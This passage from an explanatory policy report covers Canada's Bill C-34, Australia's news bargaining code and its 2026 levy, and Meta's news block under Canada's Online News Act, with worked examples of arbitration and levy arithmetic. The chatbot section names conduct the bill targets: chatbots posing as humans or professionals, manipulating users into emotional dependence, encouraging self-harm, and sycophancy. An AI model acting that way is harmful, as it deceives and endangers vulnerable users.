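A platform can then apply to the Commission for an exemption, which the Commission may grant if it finds "adequate safeguards" for children. This application is separate from the safety plan that every regulated platform must file, whether or not it wants an exemption. A good plan would help the application but would not entitle the platform to an exemption, so the bill links the two more loosely than MediaPolicy.ca and others suggest when they describe exemption as the reward for an approved plan. Cabinet may set criteria for the Commission's decision but does not have to.

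#### The duties on chatbots

The bill covers chatbots that are open to the public and capable of simulating a sustained human-like relationship, such as a friendship or therapy. Because the definition depends on what a system can do, it would probably cover general-purpose assistants as well as products sold as companions. Cabinet again sets the user threshold. The under-16 account limit does not apply to chatbots.

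Operators would have to reduce the risk that a chatbot communicates any of the seven kinds of harmful content. They would also have to guard against certain behaviour, including:

- posing as a human being, or as a doctor, lawyer or other licensed professional;
- using manipulative techniques to build an emotional attachment that may cut a user off from other people or from reality;
- encouraging suicide, self-harm or serious violence.

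If a user expresses an intention to commit suicide or seriously hurt someone, the chatbot must immediately end the conversation and direct the user to a crisis service staffed by people. DLA Piper considers this requirement almost certainly a response to the mass shooting at Tumbler Ridge in British Columbia. The Commission would also have to issue guidelines on when companies should tell the police that a user may kill or seriously injure someone, but the guidelines would not make reporting mandatory.

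The bill says that social media platforms need not adopt measures that unreasonably limit what users can say, but its main chatbot duties do not contain this protection. The Government of Canada's *Highlights from Bill C-34, the proposed Safe Social Media Act* describes the protection as if it covered all regulated services. The bill's exemption for private messages also does not cover chatbots, although many people use them for conversations they regard as private.

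AI safety advocates welcomed these rules with reservations. Wyatt Tessari L'Allié, of AI Governance and Safety Canada, called them a good first step but said much depends on the details, according to rdnewsnow's *AI safety advocates say bill a good ‘first step’ on regulation* (2026). Computer scientist Kevin Leyton-Brown wanted the government to do more about sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to tell users what they want to hear.

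### The autumn hearings

The House began debating C-34 on 21 October 2026 and had sent it to the heritage committee by early November. The committee, which planned at least 16 hours of hearings, had published a report on children and social media in June. That report recommended a duty of care, an independent regulator and the inclusion of chatbots, all of which are in the bill. The committee also recommended a ban on advertising targeted at children, but it chose not to recommend an age limit for accounts, which is now the most disputed part of C-34. Geist (2026) points out in *The Wrong Ban* that the government included the age limit and left out the advertising ban.

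#### Age checks

Witnesses who supported the rest of the bill attacked the age limit. In *Fixing the Safe Social Media Act*, Geist (2026) told the committee that the duty to act responsibly was a strong foundation but that MPs should remove the age limit. Age estimation usually relies on face scans, which can't reliably distinguish a 15-year-old from a 16-year-old. Many young adults would therefore have to show identity documents, which the bill doesn't require companies to keep in Canada. OpenMedia's director, Matt Hatfield, cited studies from Australia which found that 70 to 85% of under-16s were still on social media after the ban there. That is a poor result for a ban, though the law may have kept some of the others off.

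Critics disagree about how many adults would have to prove their age. Geist warns that tens of millions of Canadians would. MediaPolicy.ca expects platforms to approve most adults based on their search and posting history, and to demand a face scan or photo ID mainly from people who seem close to 16. Both could be right, since a platform would have to assess everyone's age but could assess most people without asking them for anything. Some advocacy groups are more worried about who would be shut out. LeBrun (2026), in *Mark Carney’s Plan to Check Ages of Social Media Users*, reports warnings of "significant harms" to vulnerable communities.

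C-34's age limit may also be unconstitutional, like the French ban for under-15s. Canada's government publishes a statement on how each of its bills fits the Charter of Rights and Freedoms, and the one for C-34 came out more than four months after the bill. Geist (2026) argues in *Making the Case Against Its Own Bill* that the statement undermines the age limit by listing less restrictive ways to protect children.

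#### What comes first

The objection about timing is easier to address. If the age limit starts before the Commission is ready, platforms will have to check their users' ages before they can earn an exemption. Emily Laidlaw, a law professor at the University of Calgary, advised the committee to delay the limit until the Commission can assess safety plans. OpenMedia made a similar request.

Cabinet could do this without an amendment, because it decides when each part of the law takes effect and which services the age limit covers. An amendment would require it to. The problem so far is the government's plan to move quickly on the age limit, which its own MPs have described inconsistently. Geist recorded that in the October debate, one Liberal called the policy a ban on accounts for under-16s, while another said it was an "earned exemption model" and not a blanket ban.

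A broader complaint than timing is that the bill settles too little. Geist counts 50 important decisions that it leaves for later, 19 to cabinet and 31 to the Commission. One government MP replied that putting everything in the text would make the bill 1,500 pages long. That was surely an exaggeration, but there is a reasonable case for leaving technical standards to a regulator that can update them. It is harder to justify leaving open which platforms the law covers and what they must do to escape the age limit. The opposition parties have concentrated on the regulator itself. Conservative MP Rachael Thomas said there were "big questions" about the scope of the regulator's authority (Collins, 2026, *MPs eager to move forward on C-34*), and the Bloc Québécois, which runs only in Quebec, wanted more transparency. OpenMedia asked that MPs from all parties vet the commissioners.

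#### The definition of hate

After C-63 was split, the platform bill, C-34, still lists "content that foments hatred" among its seven harms. It defines this as content that expresses, and is likely to spread, detestation or vilification of people on grounds such as race or religion. Content that merely offends, humiliates or expresses dislike does not count. The Conservatives want the stricter test used in criminal law, which requires "intense and extreme" hatred, according to MediaPolicy.ca.

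The government can answer that C-34 sends nobody to prison and does not require platforms to remove hate speech. Taylor Owen, a professor at McGill University, asked Conservative MPs whether he had a Charter right "to receive amplified information", since platforms could comply by not recommending hateful posts. The Conservatives worry that a company facing fines of 3% of its revenue will delete anything doubtful. Access Now raised the same concern about Brazil's bill. A narrower definition would reduce that incentive but give less protection to the people whom hateful posts target. No witness could say how platforms would behave, because the standards they would have to meet do not exist yet.

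### What a majority changes

On 5 December 2026 the committee had one day of testimony left and expected to consider amendments in the new year. The bill then needs a final House vote and Senate approval. Marc Miller, the minister responsible, says he is open to "reasonable" amendments but considers the bill's protection of free expression adequate (Karadeglija, 2026, *Government open to amending digital safety bill*). The change he has discussed most openly would widen the bill to cover video game platforms, which he left out in June and is now considering adding (Collins, 2026, *Miller considering amending C-34 to include video game platforms*).

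The Liberals now have a majority in the House, which removes most of the obstacles that held up C-63. They can limit debate and vote down hostile amendments without help from another party, and the opposition can't force an early election. The prime minister could still prorogue Parliament, but he has much less reason to. C-34 reached committee within five months, a stage C-63 never formally reached.

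C-34's progress is weak evidence that splitting the bill worked, because the government gained a majority as well as dropping the criminal provisions. The hearings suggest that the split did help, since several of C-34's sharpest critics support its central duty, whereas Geist could find almost no defenders of C-63 by its first autumn. But the majority is probably a bigger reason than the split to expect C-34 to pass.

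A majority also makes it easier to pass a bill without fixing its faults. Australia's government had to bargain with the Greens to get its duty of care through the Senate, while Miller can keep the age limit unchanged if his own MPs agree. The courts might then decide whether the limit is lawful. Even without a legal challenge, DLA Piper expects that the bill could take years to come fully into force.

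## How did Australia's news bargaining code pass, and what did it achieve?

Australia's News Media Bargaining Code passed in February 2021 because the government, the opposition, the competition regulator and the largest publishers all wanted it, and because the government gave Facebook a way to stay outside it. Google and Facebook then paid publishers roughly A$200 million to A$250 million a year, largely to keep the Treasurer from applying the code to them. The arrangement weakened in 2024, when Meta stopped renewing its deals, and the government took more than two years to legislate a response.

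### How the code works

The code binds a platform only once the Treasurer designates it. News businesses registered with the media regulator could then ask the platform to bargain, alone or as a group, and both sides would have to negotiate in good faith. If they had not agreed on a price after three months, they would go to mediation. If mediation failed, a panel of arbitrators would set the price. A designated platform would also have to warn publishers of algorithm changes likely to affect their traffic significantly. Serious breaches could cost it up to 10% of its Australian turnover.

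The panel would use final-offer arbitration. Each side submits one figure, and the panel must choose one of them unless it finds that both would seriously harm Australian news or consumers. An exaggerated bid is likely to lose under this rule, whereas an ordinary arbitrator can split the difference, which gives each side a reason to exaggerate.

Suppose a platform offers A$20 million. Both sides think the panel's own idea of a fair price could be anywhere from A$20 million to A$40 million, with every figure equally likely, and the panel picks the bid closer to its own figure. The publisher's prospects then depend on what it asks for:

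| Publisher's demand | Chance the panel picks it | Average payment |
|---|---|---|
| A$30 million | 75% | A$27.5 million |
| A$40 million | 50% | A$30 million |
| A$50 million | 25% | A$27.5 million |
| A$60 million | 0% | A$20 million |

The publisher does best by asking for A$40 million, the top of the plausible range. The platform can't bid too low either, because if it offered nothing, the panel would always pick the publisher's figure. The two bids still end up A$20 million apart because neither side can predict the panel. Many companies would rather settle for about A$30 million than gamble on the panel's choice, which is what the code's designers wanted.

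Google objected that nobody could predict how much the arbitration panel would make it pay. There was no established market price for showing links to news, so the range of plausible awards was very wide. Mel Silva, Google's Australian managing director, told senators that the arbitration model exposed the company to unmanageable financial risk.

### Google's threat and Facebook's ban

The code grew out of an inquiry that the ACCC, Australia's competition regulator, began in December 2017 and completed in 2019. The ACCC found that publishers depended on Google and Facebook for readers and so could not bargain with them on equal terms. The government first asked the companies to negotiate voluntary codes. In April 2020, as the pandemic cut publishers' advertising income, it abandoned that approach and asked the ACCC to write a mandatory code.

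The ACCC's draft of July 2020 was tougher than the bill the government introduced in December. By then the government had cut the notice period for algorithm changes from 28 days to 14 and told arbitrators to consider what publishers gained from the platforms as well as what the platforms gained from news. It had also let the public broadcasters, the ABC and SBS, take part.

On 22 January 2021 Silva told a Senate committee that if the bill became law unchanged, Google would have no real choice but to withdraw its search engine from Australia. Prime Minister Scott Morrison replied that Australia did not respond to threats. Microsoft then endorsed the code and offered to expand its search engine, Bing, which made Google's departure look less disastrous for Australia and more damaging to Google. Some critics of the code had no stake in the outcome, including Tim Berners-Lee, the inventor of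 the web, who warned the committee that charging for links could violate a basic principle of the web.

Google did not withdraw, and in mid-February it signed deals with Seven West Media, Nine and News Corp, mostly for News Showcase, a product in which it pays publishers to supply and curate stories. Newspapers reported that Seven and Nine would each receive about A$30 million a year. Google signed these deals before the bill passed, so the prospect of the law was enough to produce them. But Google had already launched Showcase in Germany and Brazil without such a law, which suggests it would have paid Australian publishers something anyway.

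Facebook had less reason to pay than Google did, because it could probably do without news more easily. It said that news made up less than 4% of what people saw in their feeds, and that it had sent Australian publishers 5.1 billion free referrals in 2020, worth A$407 million by its own estimate.

On 18 February, the day after the House of Representatives passed the bill, Facebook stopped Australians from seeing or sharing any Australian or foreign news. It also blocked the pages of state health departments, the weather bureau, fire services and charities, a few days before Australia began its Covid vaccinations. Facebook said blocking these pages was a mistake and blamed the bill's broad definition of news. In 2022 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that whistleblowers had accused the company of deliberately blocking too many pages to gain leverage, which the company denied.

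The Treasurer, Josh Frydenberg, negotiated directly with Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. On 23 February they announced a settlement in which Facebook would restore news and the government would amend the bill. Parliament passed the amended version two days later.

### What the amendments changed

The government made four changes:

- The Treasurer must weigh a platform's existing contribution to the news industry before designating it. The earlier text had asked only about bargaining power.
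- The Treasurer must give a platform at least a month's notice before designating it, which leaves time to sign more deals or remove news.
- A platform may pay publishers different amounts in the ordinary course of business without breaching the code's ban on discriminating between them.
- The two sides must try mediation, for up to two months, before either can go to arbitration.

The last two changes eased the code for designated platforms, but the first two mattered more because they let a platform avoid designation. A company could choose which publishers to pay, agree the terms in private, and point to those deals if the Treasurer threatened to designate it. Facebook said after the settlement that it could support the publishers it chose and would not automatically be forced to negotiate.

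Reuters' *Australian parliament passes news media bargaining code* (2021) reported that the law would make it compulsory for Google and Facebook to pay media companies. That was the government's aim, but the final text compelled neither company to do anything until the Treasurer acted. (The law took effect on 3 March, the day after royal assent, according to the Federal Register of Legislation (2021). The ACCC's date of 2 March is the date of assent.)

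The government still got most of what it wanted after the concessions, partly because the companies had hardly anyone in Parliament to win over. A conservative government sponsored the code, and Labor and the Greens supported it. News Corp and Nine, which own most of the big newspapers, were on the same side as the ABC and *Guardian Australia*. In Brazil, by contrast, the provision on payment for news won Globo's support but gave Bolsonaro's supporters another reason to oppose the bill. Australian publishers were also reporting on a law that would make platforms pay them, and both main parties had an obvious interest in staying on good terms with them. The ACCC's inquiry also gave the parties a justification for the code that did not come from the publishers.

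### Who was paid

The deals are confidential, so every figure for their value is an estimate. Henderson (2026), in *News Media Bargaining (Administration) Bill 2026, second reading debate*, put them at a reported A$250 million a year. The Nightly's *News media bargaining code* gives about A$200 million and lists Seven West Media, Nine, News Corp and the ABC among the recipients. Both sources have a stake in the code. Sarah Henderson is a senator from the Coalition, the conservative alliance that passed it, and Seven West owned The Nightly.

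Smaller publishers did less well. The ACCC allowed several groups to bargain collectively, including Country Press Australia, which represents local newspapers, and 23 small publishers organised by the Minderoo Foundation, a charity. This protected them from competition law but did not oblige platforms to make them an offer. Google reached agreements with SBS and The Conversation, a site that publishes articles by academics, but Facebook refused to deal with either. The Daily Aus, a news outlet popular with young Australians, says it never had a deal.

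The code quickly moved a large amount of money to news organisations. It is much harder to tell whether it produced more journalism, because it did not require publishers to spend the money on reporting and few outsiders have seen the contracts. The Treasury's 2022 review called the code a success to date, even though the regulator, the ACCC, could not fully check the terms of the deals. The review also recommended that the government consider giving the ACCC more power to obtain information about them.

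### Meta stops paying

In March 2024 Meta announced that it would not renew its Australian deals, saying that news was now less than 3% of what people saw on Facebook. The New Daily's *Publishers denounce Meta’s blackmail* (2024) reports that this would cost the industry an estimated A$70 million. If that is an annual figure, Meta had been paying around a third of the total, which roughly fits Henderson's statement that Google accounted for about 70% of the deals. Google kept renewing many of its agreements.

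Henderson was wrong to tell the Senate that Meta had broken the law, because the Treasurer had never designated the company. The government could have designated Meta, but Meta could then have removed news from its services, as it had already done in Canada. News Corp's Australian chairman, Michael Miller, told a parliamentary inquiry that Meta was "daring Australia to apply the laws". The threat of designation had worked only while Google and Meta would rather pay publishers than give up news.

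Rod Sims, who had chaired the ACCC when it wrote the code, favoured a small change to it. According to Henderson, he wanted Parliament to treat a platform as carrying news whether or not it did, so that it could not avoid the code by removing news. The Labor government instead chose a tax, the News Bargaining Incentive, which it announced in December 2024 and passed in August 2026.

### How the levy works

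The levy applies whether or not a platform carries news. Stan (2026), in *Meta, Google, TikTok, and LinkedIn now face an Australian news law*, calls it a price on refusing to negotiate. To qualify, a group must pass the A$250 million revenue threshold and run either a social media service with more than five million monthly users in Australia or a search service with more than ten million. The four companies in the title are the ones expected to qualify.

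Parliament passed the package on 20 August with support from both government and opposition, as it had the code. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese agreed terms with the opposition leader, Angus Taylor, before introducing it, according to Mediaweek's *Labor retreats on tech levy after media backlash*. The opposition then pressed for a higher rate, which led to the last-minute rise from 2.5% to 2.75%. Some early reports, including AdNews' *News Bargaining Incentive passes parliament* (2026), therefore give the old rate.

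#### A platform with A$1 billion in revenue

The levy for a given year depends on advertising revenue from two years earlier, according to *Australia* (2026), a summary by the accounting firm KPMG. If that revenue was A$1 billion, the levy is A$27.5 million.

The platform can reduce the levy by paying news businesses. A payment to a small or medium business, broadly one with turnover under A$50 million, reduces the levy by 200% of the payment's value, and a payment to a larger one reduces it by 150%. Payments to any single news group can offset at most a quarter of the levy, or A$6.875 million in this case. The platform would reach that limit by paying a large group about A$4.6 million or a small one about A$3.4 million. The minimum of eight deals also applies.

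Suppose it pays three large groups A$4 million each and five small ones A$950,000 each:

| Deals | Paid to publishers | Counted at | Taken off the levy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three large groups | A$12 million | 150% | A$18 million |
| Five small groups | A$4.75 million | 200% | A$9.5 million |
| Total | A$16.75 million | | A$27.5 million |

The levy falls to zero, and the platform has spent A$10.75 million less than if it had refused to deal. The saving is probably larger after tax, because payments to suppliers are usually deductible for company income tax and the levy, according to the Australian Taxation Office, is not. With only seven deals, the platform would owe the full A$27.5 million on top of what it had paid publishers.

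The minimum of eight deals may do little to protect small publishers. A platform could cancel its whole levy for about A$18.3 million by paying four large groups the maximum that counts for each. The other four deals could then be tiny, since neither KPMG nor Johnson Winter Slattery's *Changes to Australia’s news media bargaining laws* (2026), a law firm's summary, mentions a minimum size. The law's anti-avoidance rules might catch contracts signed only to reach eight. A platform trying to spend as little as possible would have a stronger reason than the minimum to include small publishers, because each dollar paid to them removes two dollars of levy.

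#### Where the money goes if platforms don't deal

If the platform makes no deals, the government passes the whole A$27.5 million to the news industry. The Australian Associated Press, a news agency, and a grants fund for very small organisations each get 5%. Registered news businesses divide the rest according to how many editorial staff they employ. Staff at smaller, regional or remote businesses, or at outlets serving diverse communities, count for 20% more. Presenters and opinion writers do not count. A publisher keeps its share even if it signs deals with platforms, as Julie Eisenberg points out in a commentary for the University of Technology Sydney (2026).

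In the example, publishers as a group would receive A$27.5 million if the platform refused to negotiate but only A$16.75 million if it cooperated. Country Press Australia nevertheless says the best outcome is deals, not collection of the levy. Its members may expect to benefit from the 200% rate, or they may trust a contract more than a government scheme that a later minister could change.

The same arithmetic suggests the levy may not restore what publishers lost. Henderson said the Treasury expected A$200 million to A$250 million a year at the 2.5% rate, but she didn't make clear whether that was the levy itself or the value of the deals. If she meant the levy, the new rate would raise A$220 million to A$275 million. Platforms could cancel all of it with deals worth A$110 million to A$183 million, less than most estimates of what the code had produced in 2021.

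### The objections

Google and Meta opposed the levy when the government published its draft in April 2026. Google saw no need for it, and Meta called the government's position "simply wrong", according to *Tech giants face new levy to pay for Australian news*. *Australia’s Final News Bargaining Tax Revisions Fail to Address Fundamental Concerns* (2026), from their trade association CCIA, objects that a platform owes the levy even if it carries no news, so the charge has no real connection to any benefit from news. The objection is correct, and the levy departs from the government's 2021 argument that platforms were using something valuable without paying a fair price. The levy is easier to defend as a tax on advertising that funds journalism, but then it is less obvious why platforms should choose the recipients. Researchers at UTS had argued for a simpler tax with no deal-making. Eisenberg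 suspects that the government kept the link to the old code partly because of American objections on trade.

Google also complained that the levy leaves out AI companies. The law excludes search services that rely solely or mainly on large language models, the technology behind chatbots. According to KPMG, this exempts a chatbot that answers from its own model without searching the internet, but a search engine that uses a model to summarise its results is still covered. Google has an interest in making this complaint because it competes with those chatbots for users' questions, but the complaint has merit. If people get more of their news from chatbots, the levy will cover a shrinking share of the companies that profit from news.

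Meta has paid for news it wanted for AI. Capital Brief's *Australian publishers on edge as Meta strikes AI news deals* reported, before the levy passed, that Meta had signed deals with CNN, Fox News and others abroad but was not in talks with any of Australia's largest media companies. Meta's refusal to renew its Australian deals therefore seems to reflect what it thought news was worth on Facebook, and perhaps a reluctance to pay under threat.

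Small publishers objected for a different reason. The grants fund is open only to organisations with revenue under A$150,000, a limit that Tim Duggan of the Digital Publishers Alliance said fell "at the final hurdle", according to HR Leader. Parliament rejected amendments from independent and Greens members that would have raised the limit to A$20 million and given the fund a larger share. In AdNews' *News Bargaining Incentive amendments won't flow to independent publishers* (2026), Scott Purcell, co-founder of the lifestyle magazine *Man of Many*, credited the government with listening but said the changes would miss most independent publishers. Publishers above the limit can still claim a share based on their staff, but only for people who work mainly on news about public affairs, so a magazine about watches and cars would probably get little.

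### The first deadlines

A week after the levy passed, the platforms had not shown whether they would sign deals or pay it. A company could now avoid both only by closing its service in Australia or by falling below the thresholds for users or revenue. Either would mean giving up far more than Facebook did when it blocked news in Australia for a week in 2021.

Google's and Meta's accounts follow the calendar year, so their first levy covers 2025, which ended before the law existed. Transitional rules let a broader range of deals count, including some that are partly advertising, so Google's existing contracts may reduce what it owes. Meta had stopped renewing its deals and seems likely to owe most or all of its first levy. According to KPMG, the first returns are due by 31 December 2026, and payment is due within 21 days of the assessment. That date is also the last day the two companies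 can sign deals that count for 2026.

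## Why did the same threat to withdraw news end differently in Canada?

Facebook restored news in Australia after a week because the government gave it a way to stay outside the code by paying publishers it chose. Canada's Online News Act offered no comparable option. By 2023, news was also less useful to Meta, and the company had more reason to fear that other countries would pass similar laws. It began blocking news on Facebook and Instagram in Canada on 1 August 2023, and the block is still in place in December 2026. Google made a similar threat but agreed to pay about C$100 million a year.

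### What Canada changed in the Australian model

The Canadian government had promised a law based on the Australian approach, and it introduced Bill C-18 in April 2022. Like the Australian code, the bill relied on private deals between platforms and publishers, with final-offer arbitration if talks failed. It became law on 22 June 2023.

The most important change was who decides whether the law covers a platform. In Australia the Treasurer decides. The Government of Canada's *Online News Act* (2023) applies automatically to any platform with a significant bargaining advantage over news businesses, and the platform must report itself to the CRTC, Canada's broadcasting and telecommunications regulator. Canada Gazette's *Online News Act Application and Exemption Regulations* (2024) set the thresholds, which a search engine or social media service meets if it has at least 20 million monthly users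 in Canada and its operator has global revenue above C$1 billion. Fixed criteria stop a minister from sparing a favoured company, but they also meant that no minister could settle the dispute by promising not to apply the law to Facebook, as Josh Frydenberg had in effect done in Australia in 2021.

The CRTC could exempt a platform from arbitration for up to five years, but only if it found that the platform's deals met eight criteria. Among other things, the deals had to pay publishers fairly and benefit a significant portion of independent local, Indigenous and minority-language outlets. Jason Kee, a policy lawyer at Google, complained that this effectively required a deal with every publisher, according to the Standing Senate Committee on Transport and Communications' *Evidence* (2023).

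Meta avoided the Act's duties in a simpler way, by removing all news. The Act covers only services that make news available, whether by reproducing it or linking to it, so a platform with no news has no duties under it.

### Two threats, one carried out

Geist (2023) recalled in *The Lose-Lose-Lose-Lose Bill C-18 Outcome* that supporters of the bill assured the government for months that both companies were bluffing. Australia was poor evidence of a bluff, because Facebook had lifted its news ban there after winning most of what it wanted. In May 2023, Senator Julie Miville-Dechêne asked Rachel Curran, Meta's head of public policy in Canada, why anyone should believe the threat after Facebook had backed down in Australia. Curran replied that Australia had never designated Meta and that the two sides had reached an "untidy and short-term compromise".

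Timing also made a compromise harder in Canada. Facebook blocked Australian news while the bill was still before Parliament, and the government amended the bill within days. Meta warned Canada's senators before they voted, but it didn't start its block until almost six weeks after the bill became law. By then, any change to the Act would have required another bill.

Google won its concessions in the regulations, which cabinet could still change. The September 2023 draft used a formula to set a minimum payment, which Geist's *A Reality Check on the Online News Act* described as a 4% fee on revenues. Google objected that the formula set no maximum. Several news businesses agreed, because they feared what Google's withdrawal would do to them. The final regulations dropped the formula and fixed the payment for the largest search engine at C$100 million a year, adjusted for inflation. Google could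 pay all of it to a single group of publishers. Platforms also got 180 days, up from 30, to make deals before they could face arbitration.

Meta's departure probably helped Google. Yves Giroux, the Parliamentary Budget Officer, had predicted in June that if one platform left, the other would gain bargaining power (Standing Senate Committee on Transport and Communications' *Evidence* (2023)). By autumn, publishers had already lost Facebook and could not easily withstand losing search traffic too.

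### When withdrawal pays

An exit threat is credible when the company would be better off carrying it out than complying. For a company that can withdraw one feature and keep the rest of its business, that is the case when

C + P > L

where C is the yearly cost of complying in the country, P is the expected yearly cost of similar laws that compliance would encourage elsewhere, and L is the yearly profit lost by withdrawing.

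#### The cost of complying

The Parliamentary Budget Officer's *Cost Estimate for Bill C-18* (2022) estimated that Google and Meta would pay a total of C$329.2 million a year. It assumed that the payments would cover 30% of what publishers spend on producing news. The Budget Officer's analyst told the Senate committee that in Australia, Google had covered about 20% of these costs and Facebook 10%. If the same split held in Canada, Google would owe about C$219 million and Meta about C$110 million.

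Giroux conceded that the margin of error was probably high. The government's modelling put the total at less than half his figure, according to *Big Cost, Smaller Benefit* (Geist, 2022). Split the same way, that would be at most C$110 million for Google and C$55 million for Meta.

#### What Meta would lose

Meta said that links to news made up less than 3% of what people saw in their Facebook feeds, and that it would lose little or no revenue if other posts replaced them. The second claim matters more, as a rough calculation shows. According to Canada Gazette, online advertising in Canada brought in C$12.3 billion in 2021, and Google and Meta together took 79% of it, or about C$9.7 billion. Suppose that Meta's part was C$4 billion, and that each part of the feed earns money in proportion to its size. News would then account for C$120 million. The amount Meta would actually lose depends on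 how many people look at something else on Facebook instead:

| Share of news viewing that moves to other posts | Revenue lost by blocking news |
|---|---|
| None | C$120 million |
| Half | C$60 million |
| 90% | C$12 million |

If nobody viewed other posts in place of news, Meta would do slightly better to pay even the higher estimate of C$110 million than to block news. If 90% of news viewing moved to other posts, blocking would be far cheaper than paying either estimate. Early evidence supported Meta's account. In late August 2023, Reuters reported that Canadians' use of Facebook had hardly changed, citing data from the tracking firm Similarweb. The data covered only a few weeks, but Meta has now kept up the block for more than three years, which it would be unlikely to do if it were losing much money.

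#### The cost of a precedent

Bill C-18 was modeled on Australia's law, and the budget officer had based his 30% estimate on the Australian deals, so Meta had already seen its payments in one country become the basis for a demand in another. New Zealand had announced its own bargaining code, and California was considering a fee on platforms that sell advertising alongside news. Curran told the Senate committee that blocking news in Canada would be consistent with Meta's response to a similar bill in the United States.

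The United States has about eight times as many people as Canada. If a US law cost Meta as much per person as the lower Canadian estimate, the company would owe about C$450 million a year. If, for illustration, paying in Canada made such a law 10 percentage points more likely, the expected cost of that precedent would be C$45 million a year, nearly as much as the Canadian payment itself. Even a small precedent effect could therefore decide whether a global company pays. Pablo Rodriguez, the heritage minister, tried to encourage senators by telling them that the world was watching Canada. This may have made the problem worse, because that attention was also Meta's reason not to give in.

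#### Why Google paid

Google told senators that news accounted for less than 2% of searches and that it showed hardly any advertisements beside them. The direct loss from blocking news would have been small, as it was for Meta. But blocking news would have made Google's search engine worse at its main purpose, finding what people are looking for. Google's Richard Gingras said that users "could move to another search engine with the click of a mouse".

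If Meta earned C$4 billion from Canadian online advertising, Google earned about C$5.7 billion. The C$100 million payment is less than 2% of that, so Google would do better to pay if a block drove away even 2% of its Canadian business. Google had removed news from the search results of a small percentage of Canadians for five weeks and reported no effect on their other searches. That test could not show how many people would switch to another search engine after a permanent, well-publicised block.

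Paying also set less of a precedent for Google, which was already funding news in other countries. The government said C$100 million was in line with those contributions. The amount is less than half of what the budget officer's figures implied for Google, but close to the upper limit implied by the government's modelling. Fixing the amount also removed the open-ended liability that Google had objected to most.

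#### How much the value of news explains

Facebook said news made up less than 4% of its feed in Australia in 2021 and less than 3% in Canada in 2023. Despite this small decline, Marc Dinsdale, who ran Meta's media partnerships in Canada, called 2023 "a different moment in time" because users by then spent more than half their time on video. But Facebook would probably have had good reason to keep blocking news in Australia too if the government had insisted on designating it. The different outcome in 2023 therefore had more to do with how a platform could avoid the law than with the decline of news. However, Meta stopped renewing its Australian deals in 2024, which suggests that an Australian-style compromise in Canada might only have postponed the block.

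### Who gained and who lost

Google's money goes to the Canadian Journalism Collective, an independent body that distributes it according to how many people each outlet employs to produce news. Private broadcasters can receive at most 30% and the public broadcaster, the CBC, at most 7%. That leaves at least C$63 million a year, before administrative costs, for newspapers and online outlets. Geist calculated that newspapers would have received about C$81 million under the budget officer's estimate, with most of the rest going to broadcasters. Broadcasters therefore lost much more from the smaller total than newspapers did. Some of the money may not be new, since Google was paying more than 150 Canadian publications through News Showcase before the Act.

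Publishers lost their income from Meta, which had commercial deals with 18 of them and had committed another C$18 million over three years to training, fellowships and similar programs. They also lost traffic from Facebook, which Meta estimated at 1.9 billion clicks a year, worth more than C$230 million. If that is right, publishers as a group lost over twice what Google now pays them. But Meta had an interest in a high figure. It valued each click at about 12 Canadian cents, whereas two years earlier in Australia it had used about 8 Australian cents. Some readers will have gone directly to news sites instead.

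*Old News, New Reality* (2024), a report by the Media Ecosystem Observatory at McGill University and the University of Toronto, compared Canadian news outlets' social media activity before the block and in the first year after it. Engagement with the outlets' posts on Facebook and Instagram fell by 85%. Other social networks did not make up the difference, and engagement across all the networks tracked fell by 43%. About 30% of local outlets stopped posting on social media. Engagement means likes, comments and shares, so these figures don't show how much money or how many readers the outlets lost, but they suggest that small local publishers, which the Act was partly meant to help, had trouble replacing Facebook.

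Some news still appears on Meta's services. MediaPolicy.ca's *Rumours of demise swirl for the Online News Act* (2026) reports that lesser-known outlets post stories there every day from The Canadian Press, the national news agency. A legal challenge over this has been before the regulator, the CRTC, since early 2026. If the CRTC decides that Meta still makes news available, the company could fall under the Act.

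### Talks about ending the block

Meta was still blocking news links in early November 2026, according to Murray (2026), in *Canada and Meta are talking again, but Facebook’s news blackout remains*. That month, Curran said she hoped to restore news by the end of the year through a trade agreement with the United States. Heer (2026), in *Meta Pressures Canadian Government to Modify or Lift Online News Act*, interpreted her remark as a pressure tactic.

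Two weeks later Politico reported, citing one unnamed official, that the government and Meta had been close to a deal before trade talks collapsed in August. Meta would have restored news, sought commercial deals with publishers and paid for two jobs at the Canadian Journalism Collective in return for an exemption from the Act. Marc Miller, the culture minister, called the discussions confidential, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Minister says discussions with Meta 'confidential' following reports of possible deal* (2026). On 2 December the trade union Unifor urged him in *Standing up for the Online News Act* (2026) to reject any deal worth less than Google's C$100 million a year.

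The reported terms resemble Australia's 2021 settlement, because Meta would again choose which publishers to pay. MediaPolicy.ca expects Meta to pay for articles to use in its AI products, but not for links on Facebook.

### A duty that is harder to escape

Meta could avoid paying under the Online News Act by removing news, because the duty to pay applies only to platforms that offer it. Meta gave up less than 3% of the Facebook feed and kept its advertising business. Australia's 2026 levy applies even to platforms without news. The Australian Taxation Office gives its final rate as 2.75%. At that rate, a levy on C$4 billion of Canadian advertising would come to C$110 million, about the same as the higher estimate of what Meta would have owed under the Act. But Meta could avoid such a levy only by giving up nearly all of that C$4 billion.

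In 2021 Canada's heritage department consulted on two models, bargaining backed by arbitration and compulsory contributions from platforms to an independent fund. The government chose bargaining. If it had chosen a fund and based contributions on Canadian advertising revenue, Meta would have saved nothing by blocking news. A fund that charged only platforms that carry news could still have led to a block. Google told senators in 2023 that it would have preferred a fund, and its single annual payment to the Collective now works much like one.

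A legal duty tied to a product feature can also weaken when the technology changes. Google is replacing lists of links with AI-written answers, and MediaPolicy.ca expects the company to raise this when its deal expires in 2029. The Act covers the reproduction of any portion of a news article, so it may still apply to answers that quote one, but it is less clear that it would apply to answers that only restate the facts.

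Imposing a duty only on platforms that offer a certain feature makes more sense when the feature itself is the problem. If a law made endless scrolling expensive and a platform removed the feature, legislators would have got what they wanted. Canada's government wanted Meta to keep carrying news and pay for it, so the cheapest way to comply, removing news, defeated the purpose of the law.

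## Why did child-safety bills pass where bills on speech stalled?

On 24 November 2024, Australia's communications minister, Michelle Rowland, withdrew a bill on online misinformation because she could not get it through the Senate. Four days later, the Senate passed another government bill, which barred under-16s from holding social media accounts. The Coalition, the conservative opposition, had opposed the first bill and supported the second. Politicians in Britain and Brazil who had fought rules on what adults may post also accepted rules to protect children. But broad support for child safety has not been enough to pass a law in the United States or save one in France.

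### Two Australian bills in one week

| | Misinformation bill | Minimum age for social media |
|---|---|---|
| What the law would have to establish | Whether content is false and likely to contribute to serious harm | Whether an account holder is under 16 |
| House of Representatives | Passed, 78 to 57 | Passed, 102 to 13 |
| Senate | Withdrawn before a vote | Passed, 34 to 19 |
| Coalition | Against | Mostly for |
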